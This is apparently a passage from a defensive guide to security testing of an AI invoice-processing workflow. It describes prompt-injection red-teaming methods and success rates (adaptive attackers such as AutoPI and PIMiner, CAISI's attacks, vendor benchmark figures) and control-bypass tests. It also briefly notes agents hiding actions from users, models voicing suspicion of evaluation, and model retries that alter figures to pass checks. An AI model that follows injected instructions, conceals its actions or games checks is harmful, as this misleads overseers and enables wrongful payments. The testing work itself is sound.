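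| Channel | Attempts | Planted goal achieved | Invoice handled correctly | Stopped or mishandled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email body | 60 | 0 | 57 | 3 |
| Attachment | 60 | 1 | 52 | 7 |
| Purchase order | 60 | 2 | 54 | 4 |
| Supplier record | 60 | 0 | 56 | 4 |
| Stored notes | 60 | 6 | 51 | 3 |
| All channels | 300 | 9 | 270 | 21 |

The attack success rate is 3 percent overall and 10 percent for the stored notes. All six successes with the stored notes come from two probe types that worked in every run, so an attacker who finds either one can rely on it. The other three successes each happened in only one of three runs, so a company that ran each probe once would probably have missed some of them.

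Counted another way, 5 of the 100 combinations of probe type and channel succeeded at least once in three tries. Both 3 percent and 5 percent are correct, so the company has to say which it is reporting, especially when it compares itself with published figures. The workflow correctly handled 59 of the 60 clean invoices (98 percent) and 90 percent of the invoices with planted text. Most of the difference comes from invoices that stopped and now need an employee.

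Suppose six of the nine successes involved the account number and three involved false matches. The bank-account check should stop payments to the test account if it is switched on. No later control compares an invoice below 5,000 euros with its order again, so the workflow would pay the falsely matched invoices. The company should therefore fix the false matches first, even though there are fewer of them.

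### Why a fixed suite goes stale

These 20 probe types are a fixed suite, so the company can rerun them next month and compare the results to detect changes. The results become less informative about attackers over time, because attackers write new text. Model developers also train on known attacks, so a public collection of attacks gradually measures how well a model has learned that collection. The company's own engineers may adjust the prompt until the workflow passes the suite, which can leave it protected against little beyond those 20 wordings.

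In tests in January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo to attack an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 percent of attempts. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in the office-work setting, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded in 81 percent of attempts. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the workflow.

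Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but later research found the same pattern. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get round a model's safety rules). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Google's own tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they also cite, show that even adaptive attacks can miss weaknesses. The model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36 percent when the attacker had to use a single technique, imitating the markers that separate speakers. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

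Fixed suites can also be narrow from the start. Damianakis and Psounis divide attack techniques into six classes and report that the common tests for agents cover only two to four of them. False sources, disguised text and social pressure were much more common in attacks on real defences than they are in the curated collections.

### How an adaptive tester works

In adaptive testing, a person or program changes the attack in response to what the system does. The automated version usually has three parts, which Zhang and colleagues call the Challenger, the Target and the Judge. The Challenger writes a probe, the Target (the model or agent under test) responds, and the Judge evaluates the result. The program stores each result and uses it to choose the next probe. CART at first spreads its attempts over all categories of risk, then directs more of them at categories that have produced failures.

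Damianakis and Psounis's system, AutoPI, attacks each scenario up to 529 times. The first attempt is a known attack. The next 132 each try a short line using a different variety of technique from the catalogue. When a line fails, a language model reads the record of the run and gives a reason, such as that the target treated the line as data. Another call to a language model then writes a new version with the same technique, up to three times per line. At least in AgentDojo, a program decides whether the attack succeeded, and the language model only diagnoses failures. The invoice company should divide the work the same way, because a program can compare two account numbers without error, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of Challenger and Judge changed which failures were found.

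The results depend heavily on the target. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, the known attack succeeded in 10.4 percent of AgentDojo scenarios. AutoPI's sweep through the catalogue raised the success rate to 24.4 percent within 133 attempts and to 42.9 percent within 529. A different strategy, which used all 529 attempts to rework the known attack, reached 67.0 percent. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the known attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and AutoPI succeeded in 6 with hundreds of attempts. Damianakis and Psounis did not test the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of the cost.

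Reworking the known attack had a higher success rate than the sweep but found fewer kinds of weakness. It succeeded with 20 of the 34 techniques in the catalogue, and the sweep succeeded with 31. An attack program called Climbing the Hill, which learns by trial and error before the test, broke 84.1 percent of the scenarios within 41 attempts, but more than 99 percent of its successes contained a claim of authority. The success rate helps a company judge whether attackers can get in, while the number of techniques is more useful for deciding what to repair.

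*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which carries experience over from one test to the next. It keeps a library of attack strategies, each with notes on where it works and where it fails. For a new scenario, one language model selects up to three strategies, and another writes an attack and revises it up to ten times based on the target's responses. After a round of testing, PIMiner adds successful methods to the library and notes the conditions under which others failed, so it improves even when no attack succeeds.

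Wang and colleagues tested nine models on 30 AgentDojo scenarios and 21 scenarios from IPI Arena, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. On IPI Arena, attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6 percent of scenarios at the first attempt and 42.9 percent within ten. Human attackers had averaged 1.0 percent at the first attempt. Within ten attempts, the rates were 61.9 percent for GPT-5.1, 76.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The corresponding rates on AgentDojo were 53.3, 86.7 and 3.3 percent. The test sets are small, and the two Opus 4.5 figures each represent one scenario. Still, a fixed suite may reveal little. On a third benchmark, InjecAgent, simple prewritten attacks succeeded against three small OpenAI models in 0 to 3 percent of cases, while PIMiner succeeded in every case.

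### From a successful attack to a regression case

When testers find an attack that works, they need to keep testing for it. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes doing this in two stages. During exploration, people or automated attackers look for inputs that make the system break its rules. Testers sort the successful attacks and turn some of them into repeatable tests, which they add to the permanent suites during consolidation. Zhou developed the framework with a knowledge-base assistant in a clinical research platform. The paper includes a case study but does not measure how many failures the method prevents.

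Zhou also recommends a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that the company reruns after changes to catch the return of known failures. The suite should be small, with cases from the core work and from past failures. Each run has to meet the same conditions, such as the right account in the right field, but the wording of the output can differ.

In the invoice workflow, exploration might mean giving an adaptive tester up to 50 attempts at each of the ten combinations of channel and goal, or at most 500 in total. Suppose it finds a working injection for three combinations, including one in the email body, where all 60 of the fixed suite's attempts failed. The company adds the three injections to the suite as new probe types and tries each in every channel, since a wording that works in an email may also work in an attachment. The suite grows from 20 types to 23, and a full run from 300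 attempts to 345.

Adding every successful wording would soon make the suite expensive and repetitive, and research on training suggests that the company would gain little. A study by He and colleagues compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model. PISmith succeeded in 68.75 percent of its attempts during training and RL-Hammer in 33.39 percent. But after the researchers trained the model to resist the attacks from each, unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5 percent of the time against the version trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5 percent against the version trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers attribute this partly to attackers that find one trick and keep rewording it. A test suite is not a training set, but 40 versions of the same trick would leave other techniques uncovered in either. One or two cases for each technique and channel are enough, and the remaining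 attempts are better used on techniques that the suite lacks.

The company should also keep some probes from the engineers who repair the prompt. Engineers who see the exact text that got through may forbid only that text. A reserved probe that uses the same technique with different wording will show whether they fixed the underlying weakness. CAISI wrote its attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another for a similar reason.

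The success rates of the two kinds of testing don't belong in the same chart. Zhang and colleagues stress that an adaptive tester concentrates on weaknesses it has already found, so the rate at which it finds failures does not estimate how often they happen in real use. The company can track the fixed suite's rate from month to month. For the adaptive test, it should report in how many of the ten combinations the tester succeeded, and after how many attempts.

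### Success rates in vendors' system cards

Model developers now publish injection results, mostly from their own tests. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Attackers succeeded in 0.2 percent of cases on the first attempt and in 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. The table's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same test, so Anthropic was measuring a competitor's models.

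The other figures come from press reports on system cards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an earlier test by the security firm Gray Swan, and the technology news site VentureBeat covers Claude Opus 4.6. The tests differ, so readers can only compare rows that use the same test.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
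| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
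| Claude Mythos 5 | Indirect-injection benchmark | not given | 2.6% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect-injection benchmark | not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | Indirect-injection benchmark | not given | 20.8% within 15 |

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. An attacker can easily email 25 invoices, so the company should use the success rate for repeated attempts.

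### What a vendor's figure means for a deployer

The figures are most useful for choosing a model. A company that switches from a model with a 20 percent rate to one with a 2 percent rate on the same test is probably reducing its risk. The difference between 2.6 and 2.0 percent is too small to guide the choice. Damianakis and Psounis also report that a model's resistance depends more on its family than on its general ability, so a more capable model from another developer may be easier to attack.

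The figures are a much weaker guide to the company's own workflow. The benchmark in the last five rows grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic replays a fixed set of attacks from that competition. The 2.0 percent rate is therefore for known attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the invoice workflow may succeed more often. Anthropic warns in its system card for Opus 5.5 that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security".

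Attack success also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface 17.8 percent of first attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. None of these settings resembles a workflow that reads invoices, purchase orders and its own notes.

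A low attack success rate may partly reflect safeguards around the model. VentureBeat's later article on Opus 4.8 reports that single attempts in coding succeeded 7.03 percent of the time, and 2.09 percent with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. The company should ask whether those safeguards also run when its own software calls the model. If they run only in the vendor's products, the higher rate applies.

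The vendor's definition of a successful attack may also differ from the company's. In the public version of IPI Arena, a scenario counts as broken only if the attack meets all of the scenario's criteria, which often include the agent hiding its actions from the user. In such a scenario, an agent that pays the attacker and then reports the payment would count as having resisted. The company would count the payment as a loss if the invoice was below 5,000 euros and no employee read the report.

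Tests may also make the newest models look better than they are. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

A vendor's rate is also measured per attack, not per invoice. Suppose 50 of the company's 10,000 monthly invoices are hostile and resemble the benchmark's attacks. At a rate of 0.2 percent, the company can expect one successful attack in about ten months, not 20 a month. The benchmark can't be used to estimate the success rate of one attacker who sends 50 revisions of an invoice that nearly worked.

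The company can still use the vendor's figure to interpret its own results. Suppose the invoice workflow runs on a model with a published attack success rate of 0.2 percent for a single attempt, and the company measures 3 percent. The probes may be stronger than the benchmark's attacks, or something in the workflow may be making the model more vulnerable. The breakdown by channel helps to distinguish these explanations. Excluding attempts through stored notes, the rate falls to 3 in 240, or 1.25 percent, so the company should first examine how the notes reach the model. The company learns much less if it measures 0 percent, because at a true rate of 0.2 percent, 300 attempts would produce no successes more often than not.

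## Testing whether a control can be bypassed

A forbidden payment can start with an injected instruction, but also with a model misreading an invoice when nobody is attacking it, or an employee trying to steal from the company. Bypass tests check only whether the payment goes through, whatever the cause. In its guidance on agent security for companies, OpenAI expects permissions and policy controls to stay effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Testers therefore assume that the model has already gone wrong and make the forbidden request themselves.

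### Three causes of a bypass

A payment can get past a control because the control does not cover the route the payment took, because the control checks the payment and makes the wrong decision, or because the control has stopped working and the workflow continues without it.

| Cause | Example in the invoice workflow | Trace in the control's log | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered route | An employee types an invoice into the payment system, past the bank-account check | No entry for any payment by that route | Move the check or close the route |
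| Wrong decision | The approval step compares 4,900 pounds with a limit in euros | An entry that records a pass | Correct the rule |
| Silent failure | The bank-account check cannot reach the supplier file, and the payment system treats the missing answer as approval | Entries stop, or show errors | Make the workflow wait when there is no answer |

Each cause of a bypass needs its own test. Emailing an invoice with an unlisted account tests how the bank-account check handles emailed invoices. It doesn't cover invoices that employees type in, and it will reveal a silent failure only if the check is down that day.

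Comparing the number of actions a workflow took with the number of decisions its control logged can reveal uncovered routes and silent failures without a test attack. Suppose the payment system released 10,000 payments in a month and the bank-account check logged 9,940 decisions. Sixty payments went out unchecked, and someone has to review them. If they went out on many different days, they probably took a route that the check doesn't cover. If they all went out on one afternoon, the check was probably down. The comparison can't reveal payments that the check wrongly approved, because it logs those as passes.

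### Requirements to test against

The company can take many of its requirements from published standards. OWASP's security verification standard, the AISVS, is the closest fit. According to its preface, it excludes subjective and aspirational guidance so that a tester can confirm each requirement by testing, inspection or audit. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least the second of the standard's three levels. The second level is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and the invoice workflow does both. According to *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an overview by the security consultant Beard, the chapter on agents covers human approval for high-impact actions, permission checks at run time, automatic cut-offs and a kill switch.

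These documents are still changing. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a separate Agent Control Standard in September. Requirement numbers in the AISVS can differ between versions, so a test record should give both the version and the number.

The basic requirement in NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Access Enforcement*, is that a system must enforce approved authorisations in line with the organisation's access policies. In the companion document, SP 800-53A, Pillitteri provides procedures for assessing such controls, and organisations can adapt these procedures to their own risk tolerance. The Art of Service's *Assessment Methods*, a commercial summary, explains that assessors can examine documents, interview people or run tests, and should choose the method that suits the objective, even if another is more convenient.

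A claim that nobody can bypass a control needs a test. When the engineer left the approval step off for eleven days, the written procedure did not change, and the accounts staff would have said in an interview that the step existed. According to NIST (2016), automated tests of this kind compare a desired state or behaviour with the actual one. Behaviour is the better evidence here, because the approval setting may be on while some part of the payment system ignores it. A test of behaviour can check whether an 8,000-euro payment waits for an employee.

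### Sending a forbidden request by every route

The tester first lists every route to the consequential action, which in this workflow is the release of money. Interviewing accounts staff is useful because they know the shortcuts. Payment systems also usually record which login or program created each payment, so a list of those used over the past year may include some that nobody mentioned.

The tester then sends a request that the rules forbid by each route. The workflow should refuse it, nothing else should change, and the log should contain an entry. The tester has to check each of these separately, because a system can return an error message and still leave the payment in a queue for that night's bank transfer. The tester should also look for other side effects, such as a purchase order marked as paid or an email telling the supplier to expect money.

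The log entry should name the control that refused the request. Otherwise the tester might think the bank-account check refused it, when the actual cause was a missing postcode in the test supplier's record. OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, an appendix to a draft of the AISVS, calls for logs of policy decisions with enough context to reconstruct who did what and when. OWASP's *Input threats* adds that the agent must not be able to modify these logs, and recommends real-time analysis to detect high rates of refusal. A tester can check this analysis by sending twenty forbidden requests in ten minutes and seeing whether an alert reaches a person.

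As in the injection tests, each route also needs a permitted request for comparison. In its security guidance for AI applications, Microsoft tests a rule against unapproved models by trying to deploy both an approved model and an unapproved one.

Suppose the company tries three forbidden payments by four routes, with these results.

| Route | Account not in the supplier file | Amount above 5,000 euros that nobody approved | Invoice already paid |
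|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed invoice that the model reads | Refused | Held | Held |
| Direct request with the model's login | Refused | Held | Paid |
| Invoice that an employee types in | Paid | Held | Paid |
| Edit to a payment after its approval | Paid | Paid | Does not apply |

Five of the eleven requests succeeded, although every control works on emailed invoices. The output check looks for duplicates right after extraction, so it misses requests that skip extraction. The bank-account check runs before a request enters the payment system, so it misses anything that someone types or edits there. The Art of Service's *Assess Security and Privacy Capabilities* describes the corresponding step in NIST's procedure, in which assessors judge whether a set of controls together provides the intended protection, as well as whether each control passes alone.

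All four routes end with the payment system releasing the money. The company can move the bank-account and duplicate checks to that point and have the system compare each payment with the one the employee approved. That would close all five gaps and any unlisted route through the payment system. An employee could still make a transfer on the bank's own website, so that access needs a separate limit and test.

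### Making the control unavailable

To find silent failures, the tester breaks the control on purpose in the test copy, because doing so in production could release unchecked payments to real accounts. The tester turns off the bank-account check and submits a legitimate invoice for 1,200 euros, since another control might stop a suspicious one and hide the problem. The workflow should hold the invoice and alert a named person. If it pays the supplier, the control fails open, meaning it lets everything through when it breaks, whereas a control that fails closed blocks everything.

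Besides stopping the check, the tester can slow it until the payment system gives up waiting, cut its connection to the supplier file, or switch it to a mode that records violations without blocking them. Results can differ because programmers often plan for an error message and forget about a slow answer. RAND's *Access Controls* repeats two OWASP recommendations, to deny access by default and to validate permissions on every request. Denying by default means treating a missing answer as a refusal. If the system validates every request, it also can't use a permission from earlier in the day to approve a payment during an outage, so the tester should also stop the check halfway through a batch.

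If the check fails closed, invoices pile up during an outage. The workflow handles about 330 a day, so after three days about 1,000 are waiting, and someone will want to switch the check off. The company should decide beforehand who may let payments leave unchecked and up to what amount. It should also test recovery. Once the check is running again, the waiting invoices should pass through it, and each should lead to exactly one payment.

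The kill switch can fail in a similar way. OWASP's inventory lists shutdowns that do not reach connected tools as a common mistake. To test for this in the copy, an operator can stop the workflow while ten payment requests are queued, and the tester can count how many still go out.

### The approval step

The tester first checks the approval step at its threshold. A payment of exactly 5,000.00 euros should go through, and one of 5,000.01 euros should wait for approval. The tester then repeats both payments with the equivalent amounts in other currencies.

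An approval also has to apply to one particular payment. OWASP's inventory recommends tying each approval to the exact details of the action and letting it expire quickly, so that nobody can obtain approval for one action and carry out another. In the test, an employee approves a payment of 6,000 euros to a supplier's listed account, and the tester then changes the amount or the account, which should void the approval. The approval should also fail if someone uses it twice or after it has expired. The person who entered a payment should not be able to approve it.

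The employee who approves the AI's output is also part of the control. Microsoft suggests reserving human review for high-impact or low-confidence outputs, because reviewers tire, and testing the review itself with simulated attacks. COSO distinguishes a manager who approves a match using only the AI's output, and so relies on the AI, from one who redoes the match. To test the approval step, the company can place a marked invoice in the queue with an error that appears only in the original document, such as a quantity that differs from the order. A single miss proves little, because people make mistakes, but if approvers keep passing the marked invoices, the approval step mostly repeats the model's decision.

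### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden one

The 8,000-euro order that the workflow pays in two halves is an example of a wider weakness that SC Media describes in agents: each tool call is within its limits, but the chain of calls exceeds them. Testers miss this weakness when they check only single calls or the final action. SC Media recommends testing chains of calls both where the configuration limits the tools and where software plans the agent's steps.

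The OWASP guidance on input threats calls for cumulative limits across a chain of tool calls. In this workflow, the company has to choose what to add up. It could hold a payment for approval if the payment alone exceeds 5,000 euros, if it takes the total for its purchase order above 5,000, or if it takes the supplier's total over 30 days above 5,000.

| Sequence | Limit per payment | Limit per order | Limit per supplier over 30 days |
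|---|---|---|---|
| One 8,000-euro order, two invoices of 4,000 a week apart | Pays both | Holds the second | Holds the second |
| One 8,000-euro order, two invoices of 4,000 six weeks apart | Pays both | Holds the second | Pays both |
| One purchase that a buyer splits into two orders of 4,000, a week apart | Pays both | Pays both | Holds the second |
| Honest: cleaning at 1,000 a month, one order for the year | Pays all | Holds the sixth and later | Pays all |
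| Honest: weekly deliveries at 2,000, each with its own order | Pays all | Pays all | Holds the third and later |

The limits per order and per supplier together catch all three splits, but they also hold many legitimate invoices. An employee could approve the cleaning contract once, for 12,000 euros, and the workflow could pay each month's invoice against that approval.

The software should store the running total with the purchase order or the supplier. Many agent systems keep a total only within a session, and the workflow probably handles each email as a separate session, so the total would return to zero before the second invoice arrived. The tester should also send both invoices at the same moment. If the software reads the total for each invoice before it has recorded the other, it will approve both and pay 8,000 euros.

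### Tool permissions and retrieval limits

Microsoft recommends giving each tool a manifest that lists its permitted actions and prohibits everything else. The tester uses the model's own login to call each permitted action once, then to try actions that are missing from the list. Microsoft also advises short-lived credentials, so a request with an expired credential should fail. After each refusal, the tester compares the record with its earlier state, as in test 3, because the tool may have changed something before it returned the error.

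Limits on what the model can look up need to be checked in the lookup results. To prevent leaks like that of the classified files, SC Media recommends enforcing access rights on each document or record, not only at the entry to the data source. This has to happen before the text reaches the model. In the invoice workflow, the model should see only the purchase orders of the supplier whose invoice it is processing. To test this, the tester sends an invoice from one test supplier that quotes another's order number, then reads what the lookup returned. If it returned the other supplier's prices, the limit failed, even if the model never mentioned them.

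SC Media treats a separate check of identities and access rights as a prerequisite for such a test, since a retrieval system cannot enforce access limits correctly if the identity system has set them wrongly. If the workflow identifies the supplier by the name at the top of the invoice, anyone can claim to be that supplier. The tester should therefore first check how the workflow identifies the sender.

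### Filters that use a model

Every input should reach the filter. To check this, testers put a harmless marker in the email, the attachment, a photographed invoice and the purchase order's description, then search the filter's log for each one. Any marker missing from the log is a defect. OWASP's inventory lists two such gaps as common mistakes: checking text but not images, and returning tool results to the model's context unchecked.

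The right way to judge the filter's decisions depends on how the filter works. If it is a rule in ordinary code, such as one that removes hidden text, a single reproducible miss is a defect, and the company repairs the rule and reruns the test. Timing faults, such as the one with two simultaneous invoices, are also defects, though they are harder to reproduce.

A filter that uses a model to judge whether text looks hostile will miss some attacks and block some legitimate invoices even when it works as intended. Testers therefore measure its rates of misses and false alarms, just as they measure rates for injection probes. COSO thinks the definition of a control failure may have to change for such systems, and expects companies to rely more on tolerances across several measures.

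A model-based filter should therefore never be the only obstacle to an action that must not happen. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) argues that an authorisation system should make access decisions, because language models generate plausible language without understanding obligation or consequence. CIS's guide to agents likewise encourages a deterministic check of every proposed action before execution. If testers find a forbidden action that only the filter prevents, they should report a design fault, even if the filter scored well.

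### Changing the limit itself

Someone who can raise the threshold from 5,000 to 50,000 euros can bypass the control without splitting invoices. COSO gives the example of an AI agent that posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence in a match exceeds a set threshold. In that example, any change to the confidence threshold requires approval from several people, logged evidence, a later check of sample entries and regular monitoring. COSO also says companies should separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its outputs.

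A tester can check this in production with little risk by having an engineer, using an ordinary login and acting alone, try to lower the limit from 5,000 to 4,999 euros. The system should refuse, the limit should stay at 5,000, and the log should show who tried and when. If the attempt succeeds, the company has to handle a few extra approvals. Where lowering the limit takes the same permission as raising it, success also shows that the engineer could raise it alone. For changes that go through, OWASP's inventory lists the time, author and justification as the details to record.

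The tester also tries each way of changing a control's settings. The limit may be open to change on an administration screen, in a settings file or in the database behind both, and restoring an earlier version of the workflow can bring back an earlier limit. The same applies to the supplier file's access rights, the filter's rules and the switch that sets a control to record without blocking.

As an added safeguard based on NIST's comparison of desired and actual states, a small program reads the live limit every night and checks it against the last approved value. This catches changes made by routes that nobody listed. It would miss someone who raised the limit at noon, paid an invoice and restored the limit an hour later, so the tester makes the same brief change in the copy and checks whether the change log recorded it and an alert went out.

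### Honest invoices and workarounds

Controls that block too much legitimate work can also lead people to bypass them. If the filter holds 1 percent of honest invoices, employees have 100 more to review each month, which takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each. At 5 percent, it takes 83 hours. Staff who face that queue, and suppliers asking for their money, will look for a quicker way. In this workflow, staff can type invoices straight into the payment system. They might also paste them into an AI tool the company has not approved, which COSO calls shadow AI.

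The permitted requests in a bypass test should therefore include awkward ones, such as a supplier's change of bank after the company has verified the new account, a partial delivery, a credit note, and a covering letter that asks the company to update its records with a new postal address. The tester records how many of these the workflow holds, how long they wait, and whether the person who receives them can tell why they were held.

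The company can look for workarounds in its payment records. Suppose employees type in 2 percent of invoices, and the share rises to 6 percent in the month after the company tightens the filter. Then 400 more invoices a month go through the route with the fewest controls. The company may be less safe overall, even if the filter catches more hostile emails.

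## Testing the integrity of outputs

An invoice can pass every control in the workflow and still lead to a wrong payment because the model misread it. Output-integrity testing uses five checks to establish whether outputs are faithful to their sources, well formed, unaltered, safe to process and still produced by the approved model and configuration. COSO recommends treating a generative model's outputs as claims that need validation, because the model can be confidently wrong.

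### Faithful to the source, and complete

Zhou counts an output as a factual error if it contradicts authoritative sources or omits something a competent expert would consider necessary. For an invoice, the authoritative source is the document itself, so somebody has to read it. People do this reading only once if the company keeps a reference set, a collection of inputs whose correct outputs it knows in advance. Two employees separately enter the fields from each invoice without seeing the model's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. Past payment records are a poor substitute because many of their values came from the model, so its old mistakes would count as correct answers.

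*RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when a language model should answer and when it should hand over to a person, recommends testing every update on a persistent test set and a fresh one. The invoice company might send 200 invoices a day through the live workflow with simulated payments, keeping 150 of them the same and replacing the other 50 each month as new layouts arrive.

Suppose 90 percent of the real invoices are digital PDFs, 8 percent are scans and 2 percent are phone photographs. A test set of 200 invoices in those proportions would contain only four photographs, so the company uses 100 PDFs, 60 scans and 40 photographs instead. One day's run gives these numbers of correct extractions.

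| Field | Digital PDFs (100) | Scans (60) | Photographs (40) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 100 | 59 | 39 | 198 (99.0%) |
| Invoice number | 100 | 57 | 36 | 193 (96.5%) |
| Amount | 99 | 57 | 34 | 190 (95.0%) |
| Currency | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 (100%) |
| Bank account | 100 | 55 | 33 | 188 (94.0%) |
| All fields | 99.8% | 96.0% | 91.0% | 96.9% |

The model reads 95 percent of the amounts in the test set correctly. Applying the 5 percent error rate to all 10,000 monthly invoices would overstate the number of errors, at 500, because the set contains a far larger share of scans and photographs than the real mail does. Applying each type's error rate to its real volume gives 160 wrong amounts a month, with 90 among the PDFs, 40 among the scans and 30 among the photographs. More than half of that estimate comes from a single misread PDF. Adding more PDFs to the set would make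 the estimate more reliable, while rerunning the same 100 would help little.

The perfect score for currency may also mean little. If nearly all the invoices are in euros, a model that always answered "euro" would do almost as well, so the test set needs some invoices in other currencies. Because the 31 errors could fall on as few as 13 invoices or as many as 31, the company should record how many invoices were entirely correct.

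A reference set covers only the kinds of invoice that someone put in it. To find other errors, an employee takes a sample of real invoices and enters the fields from each original without seeing what the model extracted. At the error rates above, a random sample of 60 invoices would contain at least one wrong amount 62 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent for a sample with 20 invoices of each type. The sample should include invoices on which the model reported high confidence, because mistakes made with high confidence never reach a person in a workflow that sends only low-confidence fields for review.

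Citation checks can cover every invoice. The workflow stores where on the page it found each value, and software confirms that the value appears there. This check would miss a net amount recorded as the total, because both are printed on the invoice. OWASP's AISVS sets similar requirements for systems that answer from retrieved documents, in its chapter *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*. Source references must come from the retrieval system's records, since a model can invent a citation. At the strictest level, the system must trace each sourced claim to a particular passage and flag unsupported claims before anyone sees the answer.

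The source itself may be out of date. In one of COSO's examples, a marketing team used AI to summarise competitors' product launches. A data feed stopped updating after a vendor changed its interface, and the summaries left out a major competitor's new product. The team added automatic checks of when each source was last updated. In the invoice workflow, a tester can stop updates to the purchase orders in the copy and see whether anyone receives an alert.

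None of these checks will find an invoice that the workflow never processed. To find those, the company can look for an outcome for each invoice that arrived in the mailbox, the same kind of comparison as in bypass testing. It can also check suppliers' monthly statements, which include invoices that never reached the mailbox.

### Format and business rules

A schema formally specifies the fields an output must contain and the type of each. The AISVS requires software to validate every model output against a strict schema and reject anything that does not match. For systems at its second level, the software must also log the specific type of error. Business rules then compare the values with one another and with the company's records. On an invoice, the line items and tax must sum to the total, and the bank account must match the supplier file.

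Testers don't need the model to test output validation. They take a valid record, such as an invoice with lines of 600 and 400 euros, 210 euros of tax and a total of 1,210 euros, and change it to break one rule at a time.

| Change to the valid record | What should reject it |
|---|---|
| The amount is missing | Schema |
| The amount is the text "1.210,00" instead of a number | Schema |
| An extra field marks the invoice as approved | Schema, if it forbids unknown fields |
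| The total is 1,201 euros | Sum rule |
| The invoice date is next year | Date rule |
| One digit of the bank account differs from the supplier file | Bank-account check |

If each record breaks only one rule, the tester can see from the log which rule caught it. The tester also sends valid but awkward records, such as a credit note with a negative total or an invoice whose tax differs by a cent because the supplier rounded each line separately. Rules that reject good records can also cause problems. COSO describes a shared services centre where a wrong currency setting made the reconciliation software flag several correct matches as exceptions, which delayed the month-end accounts by two days.

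Some workflows send a rejected output back to the model with a request to correct it. The model can then satisfy the sum rule by changing a number instead of rereading the page. To test for this, the company can submit an invoice on which the supplier added the lines incorrectly. The workflow should extract the printed total and hold the invoice for an employee. If it reports a total that appears nowhere on the invoice, the retry has hidden an error that the sum rule had caught.

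### Well-formed and wrong

The faulty outputs in two of COSO's cases would pass every rule of this kind. In the first, a legal team used AI to find clauses in supplier contracts that let a party end the contract without giving a reason. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. An incomplete list of clauses has the same format as a complete one, and "no such clause" is a valid answer. The team added software to identify document types and sent low-confidence faxes to a person. It also required reviewers to confirm extractions before anyone based a legal decision on them. A reference set with results for each document type would have exposed the problem, provided it included enough faxes.

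The second case concerns accruals, which are costs that a company records in the month they arise, before the invoice comes. An accounting team had an AI process that estimated accruals from each supplier's past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process didn't account for the change and recorded no accrual for the month. Schema validation can't catch this kind of error because there is no record to check. The team found the omission when it compared the month's costs with what it expected, but closing the accounts took longer, and the error contributed to an adjustment the following month.

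*Test Before You Deploy* proposes written "production contracts" that define how a model may behave, for example by requiring that outputs in JSON, a common structured data format, be valid. Both of the failures COSO describes would have met that requirement. To catch a missing accrual, the company needs a list of what should exist, such as every supplier that billed in at least ten of the past twelve months, and someone has to explain each absence.

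### From the model to the ledger

After the model answers, several programs handle the values before they become a payment and an entry in the ledger, the company's accounting record. Any of these programs can change or lose a value. COSO describes an AI process that combined logistics data from several carriers. One carrier changed its data layout, and fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports. The team added a nightly check that compared the expected fields with those received.

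The company can check the values themselves with a hash, a short string that software calculates from a piece of data and that changes if even one digit of the data changes. The program at the model boundary, where the model's response is first received, calculates and stores a hash of the invoice number and the extracted fields. A second program recalculates the hash from the ledger entry and compares the two. Both programs first have to convert the values to an agreed form, with amounts in cents and no spaces in account numbers. Otherwise, harmless formatting differences would set off an alarm for every invoice.

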